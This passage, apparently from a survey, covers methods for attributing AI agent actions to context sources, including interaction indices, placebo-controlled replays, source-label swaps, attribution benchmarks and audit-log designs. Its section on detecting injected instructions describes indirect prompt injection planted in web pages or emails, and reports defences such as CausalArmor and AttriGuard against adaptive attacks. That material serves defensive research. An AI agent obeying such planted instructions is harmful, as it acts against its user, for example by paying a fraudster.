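A source can act through several paths, sometimes with opposite effects. Mahale describes a retrieval that directly supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. In a modified version of the chain, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated share of the total is therefore 133%, which means little without the two signed effects.

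An assistant's false statement can enter its stored memory and can also influence the user's next question. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two paths by experiment. The researchers wrote a correct and an incorrect version of the same reply. They gave either version to the memory system and either version to the generator of the next question, testing all four combinations. Each conversation then continued on its own. They measured how much of the error appeared later and calculated the interaction of the two paths in the same way as for two sources.

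In 144 constructed conversations with small models, correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the question removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. The two separate corrections add up to 97.7%, so the memory and question paths hardly interacted on this measure. An investigator who deletes a false statement from an agent's conversation may therefore leave most of its influence in memory.

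### Documents that lead to the next search

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studies documents whose main value is that they lead an agent to other documents. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. It first found a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't mention a party. It then put her name into its next search and found the answer there.

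The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could make up to four searches per question. Each test deleted one document, kept the steps before it, and reran the rest. A combined score measured whether the deletion led to a worse answer, a worse next search or more turns. Over 23,322 deletions, this score had a correlation of −0.026 with how much the same document, shown alone, helped a separate reader answer the question. Documents that helped the agent's run but not the reader made up 35.7% of the total.

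The 35.7% figure probably overstates how many documents mattered. Only 3.3% of documents helped the reader at all, so the figure is little more than the share of documents with a positive score in the reruns. On average, deleting a document very slightly improved the final answer. Almost any change to a prompt can change an agent's later steps, for better or worse, and the study reports no reruns with every document left in place to show how often this happens by chance.

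The agent's searches provide more direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. Names that helped distinguish relevant from irrelevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. However, some of the useful names may already have been in the question.

The study didn't test deletions from the final prompt, but in the Lingle example such deletions could miss the earlier passage's role. The agent needed that passage to find the one that gives Lingle's party, but once it has the later passage, the earlier one may add little to the answer.

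### Successes that a rerun produces anyway

A replay gives the agent a second chance, so it may do better for reasons unrelated to the change. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) corrects for this with a placebo. In a simulated back office of an online retailer, a model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue, repeating this five times. For the placebo, it does the same five times with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

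On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, although nothing had been corrected. After they subtracted the placebo, the score was −0.6. Without a placebo, an investigator could easily have credited those successes to the change being tested.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the change. From the first irreversible action, the agent recovered on its own only 3.5% of the time, partly because the researchers had kept only failed runs in which it rarely recovered from that point. Recovery rates can also differ within a single run. In one example, the agent failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete.

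| Replacement action | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the placebo | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 42: change a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| Step 43: send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

With only five continuations, a difference between three successes and none could easily be due to chance. But even with many more, repairs at several different steps could work. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could work, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the investigator has found where the failure began.

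For the supplier's email, the equivalent of a placebo trial is to restart the agent several times from the moment the email arrives, both with and without the email, and compare how often it pays. If the true probabilities are 0.90 and 0.085, twenty runs of each will show the difference clearly. To detect the direct effect of 0.05 by counting payments, the investigator would need about 700 runs with the email in the final prompt and 700 without.

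## Checking attributions against known causes

In Mahale's chain, the experimenter chose in advance which steps would be idle, so crediting one of them was clearly a mistake. With a real payment, the true causes aren't known, and an attribution's internal consistency doesn't show that it is correct. Shapley values add up to the change in score even if half of that change came from a badly worded placeholder. Comparing sampled values with exact ones only checks the sampling.

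Researchers instead compare attributions with something they know independently. Their tests can prove quite different things.

| Test | What the researcher does | What success shows | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cause | Adds a source known to produce the action and checks whether the method finds it | The method can find causes of that kind | Whether it finds weaker or shared causes |
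| Unseen ablations | Uses the credits to predict the scores of new subsets | The credits describe the score on subsets like those | Whether the score reflects what the agent does |
| Fresh runs | Removes a highly ranked source and lets the agent act again | The removal changes the action | Whether the credit is divided correctly |
| Matched swap | Changes one property of a source, such as its stated origin, and nothing else | That property affects the agent | How much the source's content contributes |
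| Human labels | Compares the ranking with sources that people marked | The ranking agrees with a reader's account of the run | Whether the agent used those sources |

### Interactions in 450 tasks

In their study of unauthorised sources, Liao and colleagues used several of these tests on the same tasks. They wrote 250 of the tasks themselves and adapted 200 from two existing benchmarks, one covering retail and airline service and the other function calls. Each of the 450 tasks has eight removable sources, one correct action and three targets (the tool and two of its arguments), for a total of 1,350 targets.

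For each target, they labelled a source "valid" if it had the authority to settle the matter and supported the correct answer, and "invalid" if it lacked that authority and supported a competing answer. All other sources were "neutral", including unauthorised ones that agreed with the correct answer. The tasks deliberately mix good and bad evidence, so the error rates below don't measure how often agents make mistakes in actual use.

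The researchers used the scores that four open models gave to all 256 subsets to calculate how much of the interaction strength belonged to unauthorised competitors. Their main measure splits each interaction's strength equally among its sources, so if one of three sources is an unauthorised competitor, a third of the strength counts. A cruder measure counts the full strength of any interaction that includes an unauthorised competitor. They then subtracted the average share obtained with shuffled labels from each share.

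| Prompts used as background | Excess, proportional | Excess, any member | Correlation with the effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over partial prompts (Shapley) | +0.027 | +0.071 | 0.08 |
| Empty prompt (Harsanyi) | +0.027 | +0.058 | 0.04 |
| Full prompt | −0.004 | +0.012 | 0.24 |

The averaged excess was positive in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is small, and it disappears near the full prompt.

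The last column compares each target's share with the change in its score when all its unauthorised competitors are deleted from the full prompt. The correlations for the averaged and empty-prompt measures are close to zero, so these measures are almost no help in identifying which calls would change most without those sources.

The excess may also reflect competition more than a lack of permission, as the reversal among sources competing for the same decision suggested. Here is that comparison beside two looser ones, which also match each unauthorised competitor with another source from the same task:

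| Matched source | Difference in share |
|---|---|
| Has a similar effect on its own | +0.076 |
| Also contains concrete values or other operational content | +0.009 |
| Competes for the same decision, where possible | −0.018 |

These differences use the cruder measure, so they can't be compared directly with the +0.027. But the excess shrinks as what the comparison source offers the agent becomes more like what the unauthorised one offers.

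### Changing only the stated source

A matched swap can separate the effect of authority from the effect of competition because it changes only the label on the competing content. The researchers kept all the valid and neutral sources in the prompt and added one competing sentence, labelled either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. The sentence had the same wording and position in both versions. For a task where the correct tool was "Exchange Items", one such sentence was "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items".

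The competing sentence lowered support for the correct answer by 2.08 log-odds when it was labelled trusted and by 1.10 when it was labelled untrusted. The models responded to the label, but the sentence still had about half as much effect when labelled untrusted as when labelled trusted.

The researchers then had five models write complete actions. Changing the label changed the tool or argument in 5.4% of cases for competing sentences, compared with 1.7% for sentences that supported the correct answer. The gap averaged about four percentage points across the models, but ranged from 0.2 for Qwen3-4B to 8.7 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

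Most of these changes were improvements. When the competing sentence was relabeled from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so this is good evidence that the stated source affects how the agents use the other information available to them. Because the label was only text, the result doesn't show that they would respond the same way to real differences in origin, such as whether a record came from a company database or a web search.

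An explicit rule about which sources had authority also helped, reducing errors with untrusted competing sentences from 14.9% to 9.5%. Nearly all the benefit came from Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, and Llama, whose rate fell from 13.7% to 7.4%. DeepSeek's error rate rose slightly.

Labels matter much less when an untrusted source is the only one with the answer. In a separate test on two models, the researchers removed a valid source, then restored the same fact either as trusted evidence or as an outsider's note. The models were wrong 58.7% of the time without the fact, 6.1% with the trusted version, and 7.7% with the outsider's note. The two versions led to the same answer in 96.9% of cases. An invoice agent whose directory is down is in a similar position, since the only account number it can see is the one in the email.

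### Predicting which actions will change

The study's largest test of behaviour removed one valid source at a time and ran the models with and without the unauthorised competitors. The presence of the competitors changed the action in 24.6% of 12,120 comparisons.

This doesn't mean the competitors caused an error in a quarter of the cases. Qwen3-4B, for example, was wrong 27.4% of the time with them and 27.3% without them. When a valid source was missing, the remaining text often didn't contain enough evidence to determine the answer, and deleting more of it seems mostly to have replaced one wrong guess with another.

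A stricter criterion requires the agent to be right with the full context, wrong without the valid source, and right again when the unauthorised sources are also removed, as in the baggage example. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of comparisons overall, and in 0.5% to 4.1% for individual models. Even then, the test doesn't show which unauthorised source misled the agent, because it removes them all together.

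The researchers asked whether interactions could predict the 24.6% of cases in which the action changed. They report AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen changed case above a randomly chosen unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of Shapley interaction strength involving unauthorised competitors | 0.813 |
| Absolute effect on the score | 0.849 |
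| Both together | 0.868 |

The interactions carry information about behaviour. In the tenth of cases with the highest Shapley share, 71.7% of the actions changed, compared with 3.8% in the lowest tenth. But the simpler predictor does better and needs far fewer scores. Adding the interactions to it raises the AUROC by 0.019, a real but small gain for the extra work of scoring every subset.

A comparison in the appendices is less favourable to the Harsanyi share. It tested how well each method predicted the change in score when all the unauthorised competitors were deleted from the full prompt. Leave-one-out effects had a rank correlation of 0.65 with this change, while the Harsanyi share, with interactions of up to three sources, had one of 0.04. This is partly to be expected, because leave-one-out effects are also measured by deleting a source from the full prompt.

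In another test, the prompts lacked a valid source, and the aim was to predict which wrong answers an untrusted but correct note would fix. Harsanyi interactions had an average AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.718 for leave-one-out. Harsanyi interactions were better for one model, Qwen, but leave-one-out was better for the other, Mistral. The notes fixed about 87% of the errors, so there was little variation to predict.

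For these reasons, the researchers treat interactions as a secondary tool. They use the matched swaps to show that stated authority affects the agents, and fresh runs to show that unauthorised evidence can still change an action. The interactions then help locate combinations worth investigating. The summary measure leaves out their sign, so a large share could mean that the unauthorised sources pushed the agent either towards the correct answer or away from it.

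The labels are another source of uncertainty. Outside annotators relabelled 300 of the targets. With their labels, the averaged excess on those targets was +0.012 and the excess near the full prompt was −0.013. The pattern is the same, but the effect is so small that even slight disagreement about what counts as unauthorised could change it.

### Additive effects that predict well

Liao and colleagues used interactions to predict behaviour but didn't test whether adding interactions improves the prediction of new subsets. Liu (2026) did test this in *More Is Not Always Better*, but for the parts of an agent instead of the contents of its prompt. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a model's instructions: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. Liu scored each combination from 0 to 1 on the quality of the model's answers to 100 questions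 that require combining several facts, so the scores measure success at a task rather than support for one tool call.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Liu fitted one formula with a separate effect for each component and another that added effects for pairs of components. Liu tested both by leaving out each combination of components in turn and predicting it from the other 31.

| Formula | Parameters | R² on the fitted combinations | R² on the combination left out |
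|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 6 | 0.916 | 0.872 |
| Single and pair effects | 16 | 0.937 | 0.748 |

Adding pairwise interactions improved the formula's fit but made its predictions worse. With 16 parameters and 32 scores, the formula was partly fitting noise. An investigator with similarly few noisy scores could easily make an attribution less accurate by adding interactions.

Liu concludes that the effects of the components are mostly additive. This may be too strong, because one component, tools, dominates the result. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043. The presence of tools alone explains 86% of the variation (calculated from the 32 published scores). Part of that difference arises because the tool instructions also told the agent how to submit its answer, so agents without them lacked that information too.

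The additive formula predicts scores poorly for agents that do have tools. Under the formula, reflection raises the score by about 0.006 whatever else is present. But when Liu repeated the experiment ten times, adding reflection to an agent with only tools lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.193.

Interactions are hard to estimate here too. In the first run, structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the tool-using agent's score by about 0.07, but together they lowered it by only 0.013. The Harsanyi interaction of all three components was +0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352. Liu describes this result as exploratory, and caution is warranted because it was the largest interaction in the data, its interval almost includes zero, and the same interaction was about 0.01 on a set of mathematics problems.

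The repeated runs allow a partial check. With tools present, the interaction between reasoning and reflection was 0.126 in the first run:

0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126

Using the averages of the ten runs, the interaction is 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = 0.045. The first estimate was almost three times as large. Overestimates like this are common when someone selects an effect because it looks big.

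### A more accurate score or a better index?

An index can also be calculated exactly, but from a proxy for the score that matters. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *CASI*, for a search engine that shows advertisements. For each request, a model writes five search queries, the system merges their results, and an auction selects the advertisements. The aim is to credit the individual queries, which are the sources here.

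The researchers could measure the value of any subset by replaying the auction, but this was too slow for training, so they trained with a faster evaluator that estimates the value. To check the resulting credits, they replayed all 31 non-empty subsets at least three times each for 1,200 requests and calculated Shapley values from the results. The table shows the median cosine similarity between these Shapley values and the credits from each rule, using two fast evaluators.

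| Credit rule | Evaluator used in training | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (the CASI method) | 0.424 | 0.601 |
| Value of each query alone | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.380 | 0.598 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 0.227 | 0.280 |

With the training evaluator, crediting queries from all subsets gave a similarity 0.036 higher than scoring each query alone, and the 95% interval just excluded zero. With the second evaluator, this advantage disappeared. Changing the evaluator raised the similarity by about 0.18, five times as much as the best change of crediting rule. The comparison even favours CASI slightly, because its scores and the reference values are both Shapley values.

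The likely reason is that the training evaluator was less accurate for larger sets. The median similarity between credits from the evaluator and the replay was 0.50 when a query was on its own, but only 0.13 when the other four queries were present. Overall, when adding a query changed the value, the evaluator correctly predicted the direction of the change only 59% of the time. Scoring more subsets therefore gives the index more information but also more errors.

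Cheng and colleagues also prove that with four or more sources, the score of each source alone, every leave-one-out effect and the total are not always enough to calculate the Shapley values. In general, the scores of the remaining subsets are also needed, but they help only if they are accurate enough.

The credits were still useful in training. Before this training, the model's sets of five queries were worth 60.3 on average in the auction replay. Training with the credits raised that to 66.7, while crediting each query by its value alone lowered it to 55.0 and giving all five the same reward lowered it to 43.3. Better training results don't prove that the credit for any one query was correct, since errors in individual cases can average out over many requests.

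### Is a labelled source a cause?

Experiments with known scores tend to be small or artificial. Another approach is to take realistic runs and have people mark where each action came from. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, whose airline example showed that a tool and its arguments can have different sources, built such a benchmark, called A3Bench. It contains 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs, of four kinds:

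- which policy governed an action
- where an argument's value came from
- how an earlier failure led to a later action
- what led to an unsafe action

Each question has one labelled source, the place where the relevant basis for the action first took effect. A typical run has 23 earlier steps, so a guess is unlikely to find the source.

The researchers tested existing attribution methods on 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's weights aren't public, so each method used a small open model as a proxy. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first. Temporal gain, from Qian and colleagues, reveals the history piece by piece. The last column shows the benchmark researchers' own method, which uses the proxy's gradients and the wording of the question.

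| Proxy | ContextCite | Leave-one-out | Temporal gain | Gradients and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 42.4% | 45.2% | 25.9% | 37.8% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 37.6% | 32.5% | 0.1% | 57.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.9% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 53.5% |

ContextCite and leave-one-out matched the known cause in about a third to just under half of the cases. This is far better than chance but not reliable enough to identify the source of one disputed payment. A mismatch can have at least three explanations other than a wrong attribution, so these results don't establish that the methods are wrong about causes more than half the time.

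The small proxy may respond to the context differently from GPT-4.1. The ablation methods also were not given the question, so they ranked sources for the whole action, and no single ranking can put both the cancellation policy and the message with the booking number first.

The researchers showed how much the question matters by keeping the run and action the same and changing the question they gave their method. They measured the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the labelled source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The average was 0.67 with the original question. With a question about a different aspect of the same action, it fell to 0.36 when measured against the original source, but was 0.70 against the source for the new question.

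The third reason is that the label may not mark a cause in the sense that ablation measures. In one run, a customer-service agent finds the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history at step 12 and uses it to update an order at step 17. Later it uses the ZIP code again to update the customer's address. The labelled source is step 12, where the number first appeared. But deleting step 12 from the final prompt might change nothing, since the agent could still copy the number from step 17, and in that case a low leave-one-out effect for step 12 would be correct.

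This kind of mismatch was common. The researchers also built a complete system that combines rankings from the three proxies and uses another small model to settle disagreements. When it chose the wrong source for an argument's value, it had picked a later mention of the same information 73% of the time. Here is how often the system found the labelled source, compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the run directly:

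| Question | Combined system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing policy | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Cause of an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All | 64.5% | 60.4% |

A model that only reads the transcript did much better at identifying where values came from. Finding the first appearance of a ZIP code, for example, is partly a text search, which doesn't require knowing what the agent would have done without the ZIP code. Both approaches did best on unsafe actions. Those runs come from a security benchmark whose designers plant malicious instructions, so the labelled source is often also a cause they put there deliberately.

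The other labels depend more on judgement. GPT-5.6 proposed them and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 cases they both examined, but across the whole benchmark at least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the labels because another source was also plausible. The researchers settled these by discussion. They say the labels describe the visible history of a run, not the causes inside the model.

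A policy label can identify the rule that applies to an action even if the rule didn't cause the action. For example, one rule in the benchmark requires an agent to get explicit confirmation before it changes a customer's address. A reader who sees the agent ask for confirmation will naturally cite this rule, but the agent might have learned in training to confirm such changes, in which case it would ask even if the rule were deleted. The label would still be correct about which policy applies, which may be what a compliance officer wants to know.

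To find out whether a labelled source is also a cause, an investigator has to change it where it first appears and rerun the agent from there. For the ZIP code, this means replacing 77242 in the order history at step 12 with another valid ZIP code. If the new ZIP code appears in the final address update, it came from step 12, however many times the agent copied it on the way.

### Detecting injected instructions

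Attacks on agents provide many cases in which the cause was planted. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent reads while doing a task for its user. Security benchmarks plant such instructions and record whether the agent obeys them. Some defences use attribution to detect when an agent is about to obey them.

*CausalArmor* checks an action only if it could do harm, such as sending a message or writing a file. It removes the user's request, then each tool result in turn, and uses a proxy to measure the effect of each removal on the action:

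effect of X = [log P(action) − log P(action without X)] / number of tokens in the action

The defence uses leave-one-out effects, adjusted for length. Normally the user's request should have the largest effect. If a tool result has a larger one, the defence treats that result as suspicious. Another model then rewrites the result to remove instructions while keeping the facts. The defence also hides the agent's later reasoning, and the agent chooses its action again.

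On a benchmark of attacks that adapt to the conversation, the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%, though the tasks took 38% longer. A classifier trained to recognise malicious text reduced attack success almost as much, to 5.6%, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks to 55.1%.

*AttriGuard* rewrites all the tool results in a more neutral form instead of deleting them, turning commands into reports of what a text contains and weakening claims that an action is necessary. It then reruns only the agent's latest step and blocks the original tool call if the rerun doesn't produce a similar one. This resembles a matched replacement, because the rewriting is meant to keep the facts and remove the pressure to act.

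In tests with four models and fixed attacks, no attack succeeded. The agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by about 3%, and they used roughly twice as many tokens. When the attacks could adapt to the defence, 6.6% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 with this defence, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% with other leading defences. The tests excluded tasks in which the user explicitly asked the agent to let outside text determine its actions, such as doing whatever a shared to-do list says.

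*TracLLM*, which Yanting Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is meant for investigations after an attack. It looks for the passages in a long context that contributed most to an output. To save time, it scores groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them and repeats until single passages are left. A natural way to test it is again to plant malicious passages and check whether the method finds them.

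These results are useful for security, but they don't validate a full attribution. CausalArmor only has to determine whether a tool result matters more than the user's request, so it can get the size of both effects badly wrong and still reach the right decision if it ranks them correctly. AttriGuard has to determine even less, because it gives one yes-or-no answer about all the tool results together and doesn't identify which one was responsible.

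A low attack success rate also depends on more than the accuracy of the attribution. In CausalArmor, much of the reduction in successful attacks comes from the model that rewrites suspicious text. At the most cautious setting, the defence would clean every tool result regardless of its effect, so attack success could be very low even though the attribution played no part in choosing what to clean. The researchers also tested different proxies indirectly, by how many attacks got through, because they couldn't calculate the true effects for a closed model.

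Successful injections are also relatively easy to attribute. In CausalArmor's data, the user's request often barely affects the malicious action, while one tool result affects it very strongly. A stale preference or a carelessly written company note usually produces a much smaller difference. Chlenski and colleagues found that proxies are most reliable when one piece of text dominates, so good results on attacks may not carry over to ordinary mistakes.

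A large effect doesn't prove there was an attack either. When a user asks an agent to pay the attached invoice, the agent has to get the account number from the invoice, so deleting the invoice will stop the payment.

In the invoice example, a detector would succeed if it flagged the fraudulent email before the payment went out, whether it credited the company's note with 0.70, 0.35 or nothing. To test those credits, a researcher would need to plant several ordinary records with known joint effects, such as a note that matters only alongside an email, two copies of the same fact, and a record that makes the action less likely. The researcher could then check whether the method distinguishes these cases and whether its credits correctly predict how fresh runs change.

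## Using an attribution as audit evidence

A company that wants to prevent another payment can settle most doubts about an attribution by running its agent again. An insurer, a regulator or a court has to rely on someone else's analysis, and the author of the note or the supplier of the agent may dispute it. These readers need:

- a question, fixed before the analysis
- a complete and unaltered record of the run
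- a result that a second analyst would also get
- a known rate of error
- a way for the other side to test the result

A subset ablation can meet the first requirement, because the analyst has to make every choice explicitly. Nguyen asks analysts to specify five items, which define the question. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that also covers how the analyst got the answer, including the sampling budget, a test of stability and the method's known failures. Their two worked examples take one paragraph each, so the checklist need not be a burden.

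Stating the question also prevents false disputes, such as one between an expert who reports the note's leave-one-out effect and another who reports its Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey would check that two methods explain the same output, divide the input in the same way and use the same comparison case, and then measure each method's sampling error, before concluding that they disagree. For interactions, the index and the anchor should also be checked.

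### What a record can prove without ablation

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw leaves on a computer's disk. They copied the disk after each action and compared the copies. The session transcripts contain the user's messages, every tool call with its arguments and result, and whatever reasoning the model's provider returned. In the invoice case, such a transcript could prove that the agent read the email and then paid into the new account.

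But OpenClaw doesn't store the full prompt from which the model chose its action. An investigator can partly rebuild it from the files the agent read or wrote, but not if a user has edited those files directly. Separate log files can show which tools the agent had, but OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours. The missing prompt is a serious problem for ablation, which measures every leave-one-out effect against the real prompt. If the investigator rebuilds that prompt wrongly, the measured effects may be accurate only for the rebuilt prompt, which the agent never saw.

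*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a company requires a phone call before any payment into a new account. If the software doesn't record these calls, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rule, however much else it records.

Nian and colleagues also grade how well a record resists tampering, from no protection (level 0) to digital signatures that outsiders can verify (level 3). A level-3 system from the same research group added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call. However, it doesn't record the whole chain of delegation behind a call, and Nian and colleagues have not yet demonstrated a complete audit.

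A signature proves that nobody has altered an entry, but not that all the entries are there. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, start from the problem that the system under investigation produces its own record. In their design, recorders outside the agents' control number every entry on each channel, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. This doesn't help with channels that nobody records. They also limit what an investigator may claim:

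| Tier | Evidence | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed and complete record from one recorder | What the system recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus counterfactual reruns with intervals | Causation |
| E3 | The same, plus independent recorders in other organisations | The person or organisation behind the act |

Under these rules, a log alone never supports a causal claim, and neither does an ablation based on a log that someone could have edited. HANSARD is still an unbuilt design, and the paper concedes that E2 may be out of reach for closed models whose providers change them without notice.

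They worry in particular about harmful acts spread over several interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. To detect this, they calculate

ρ = (effect of removing all − sum of the separate effects) / effect of removing all.

The same formula works for sources. For two copies of the email, ρ is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, so the separate effects capture none of the combined effect. For the invoice, ρ is (0.80 − 1.40)/0.80 = −0.75, because the email and the note depend on each other.

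In *Audita*, Du and Chen have each agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on. They treat a citation as an admission, whereas Sardianos and colleagues give an agent's account of its own reasons no causal weight. Sardianos and colleagues' rule seems wiser, because the reasons that language models give are unreliable. Audita reruns the system to confirm a cause before reporting it, but it finds candidate causes by following citations, so it could miss a note that the agent used without citing.

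Du and Chen also show that a dishonest participant can make an innocent one a real cause of harm. In their example, an agent does harm only when a certain message from the innocent participant is present. The invoice fraudster could do something similar by writing "please process this under your note on account changes". If the agent then pays only when the note is present, an ablation will correctly show that the payment depended on the note, even though the note's author did nothing wrong.

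They would blame a participant only if it caused the harm and also broke a duty set out in advance. The verdict then depends heavily on which duties are chosen. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and varied only the standard of duty, 69.8% of the culpability verdicts changed.

### What a record needs before anyone can ablate it

Mahale sets out twelve things that a provider of a high-risk system would have to record before anyone could trace a decision to part of an agent's run. They build up in levels:

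- L0: the documents and logs that the EU's AI Act asks for
- L1 (R1 to R4): an investigator can put the steps in order
- L2 (R5 to R9): an investigator can rerun a step with a different action and the same random numbers
- L3 (R10 to R12): the attribution can withstand a challenge from an opponent

Mahale designed the list for resampling an agent's steps. The last column below applies it to an ablation of the final prompt.

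| Item | What the provider records or keeps | Does a subset ablation need it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The order of the steps and which output each one used | Yes, to rebuild the prompt |
| R2 | The type of each step, such as a retrieval or a tool call | Not strictly, but it helps in dividing the prompt |
| R3 | The input and output of every step | Yes |
| R4 | The rule that defines the outcome, with no model call in it | Yes, to decide which calls count as the same |
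| R5 | The key behind each random choice | No, because fresh runs average over chance |
| R6 | The probabilities from which the model sampled | No, but they help show whether the model has changed |
| R7 | The model version, software and hardware | Yes |
| R8 | Whether each tool is safe to run again | Only if the test continues past the call |
| R9 | The outside data that each tool read, and when | Only if the agent looks things up again |
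| R10 | The run's record for as long as the technical documentation | Yes, if a dispute may come years later |
| R11 | Who holds which part of the record, and how the parts join | Yes, if several firms are involved |
| R12 | Effects with their signs, and how often a ratio was undefined | Yes, or the directory record's restraining effect disappears |

An ablation therefore needs less than a full replay. In particular, it doesn't need R6, which Mahale considers the most demanding item. R5 adds no burden if developers build it in from the start, but nobody can add it after the event.

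The list doesn't cover the analyst's choices, such as how to divide the prompt and what replaces a removed source, so a report on an ablation has to add these. No provider has tried to meet the specification yet. Mahale leaves open how keeping such detailed records for ten years would fit with data protection law.

### Would a second analyst agree?

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested the repeatability of a different kind of explanation, a *circuit*, which is a set of connections inside a model that supposedly produces a behaviour. The test used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections in this analysis, and the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

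Mahale identified seven choices that an analyst has to make, including how to remove connections and how to measure success, and took every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file with a regulator. It gave the part of the model responsible (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the work was spread. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. The *flip rate* is the chance that two of these analyses give different statements:

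F = 1 − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / [N (N − 1)],

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that gave statement c.

| What all the analysts have in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| The model, the task and the software | 73.2% |
| Also the removal operator | 70.1% |
| Also the measure of success, but not the removal operator | 59.4% |
| Only circuits of equal size compared, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

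The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. The circuits also differed, and half of all pairs shared at most about 4% of their connections.

Some of these flips may not be real disagreements, because analysts who choose different measures of success are partly answering different questions. Two of the four measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, resemble the full and the empty anchor, respectively. Comprehensiveness usually means how much performance a model loses without the circuit, and sufficiency usually means how well the circuit performs alone. But the choice of measure can't explain all the flips, because the flip rate was still 59.4% when every analyst used the same one.

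The 73.2% figure itself doesn't apply to context attribution, because it comes from one small model and one task. A circuit search also has to pick perhaps 200 connections out of tens of thousands, whereas an investigator with eight sources can score every subset, and anyone can read the sources.

The general problem applies to context attribution too, because it also involves several defensible choices. For example, Liao and colleagues' results depended on the score formula and the removal operator.

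The invoice shows how much depends on the wording of the claim. Suppose ten analysts have the same eight exact scores and each uses a different index to find the source or combination with the largest credit. Five would name the email alone: those using leave-one-out effects, Shapley values, Banzhaf values, Fourier coefficients and interactions counted from the full prompt. The other five would name the email with the note: those using Harsanyi interactions, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. The flip rate is

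1 − (5 × 4 + 5 × 4) / (10 × 9) = 0.56.

Yet all ten give the email more credit than the note, so on that narrower claim the flip rate is zero.

Mahale would accept a statement as evidence only if a large enough share of the defensible analyses, such as 80%, agree on it. The provider would have to declare in advance which analyses count and publish the program that turns results into statements. A regulator could apply this test without deciding which analysis is best.

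A provider could make a result look stable by declaring only analyses that are sure to agree. Mixing analyses that answer different questions can also mislead, by making a sound result look unstable. It would be better to keep the question, the index and the anchor the same, and vary only choices that should not matter, such as the wording of a placeholder. Agreement still wouldn't prove that the result is right, since every analyst could be working from the same incomplete record.

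### What an error rate would measure

US federal courts consider a method's error rate, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Sardianos and colleagues treat it as a design target rather than a legal test, and note that national law governs admissibility in the EU.

If an analyst directly compares 200 runs of the agent with the note to 200 runs without it, a 95% interval describes the uncertainty in the difference. But nobody knows how often an attribution method names the true cause of a disputed action. Even the labels in Liu and colleagues' benchmark don't always mark causes.

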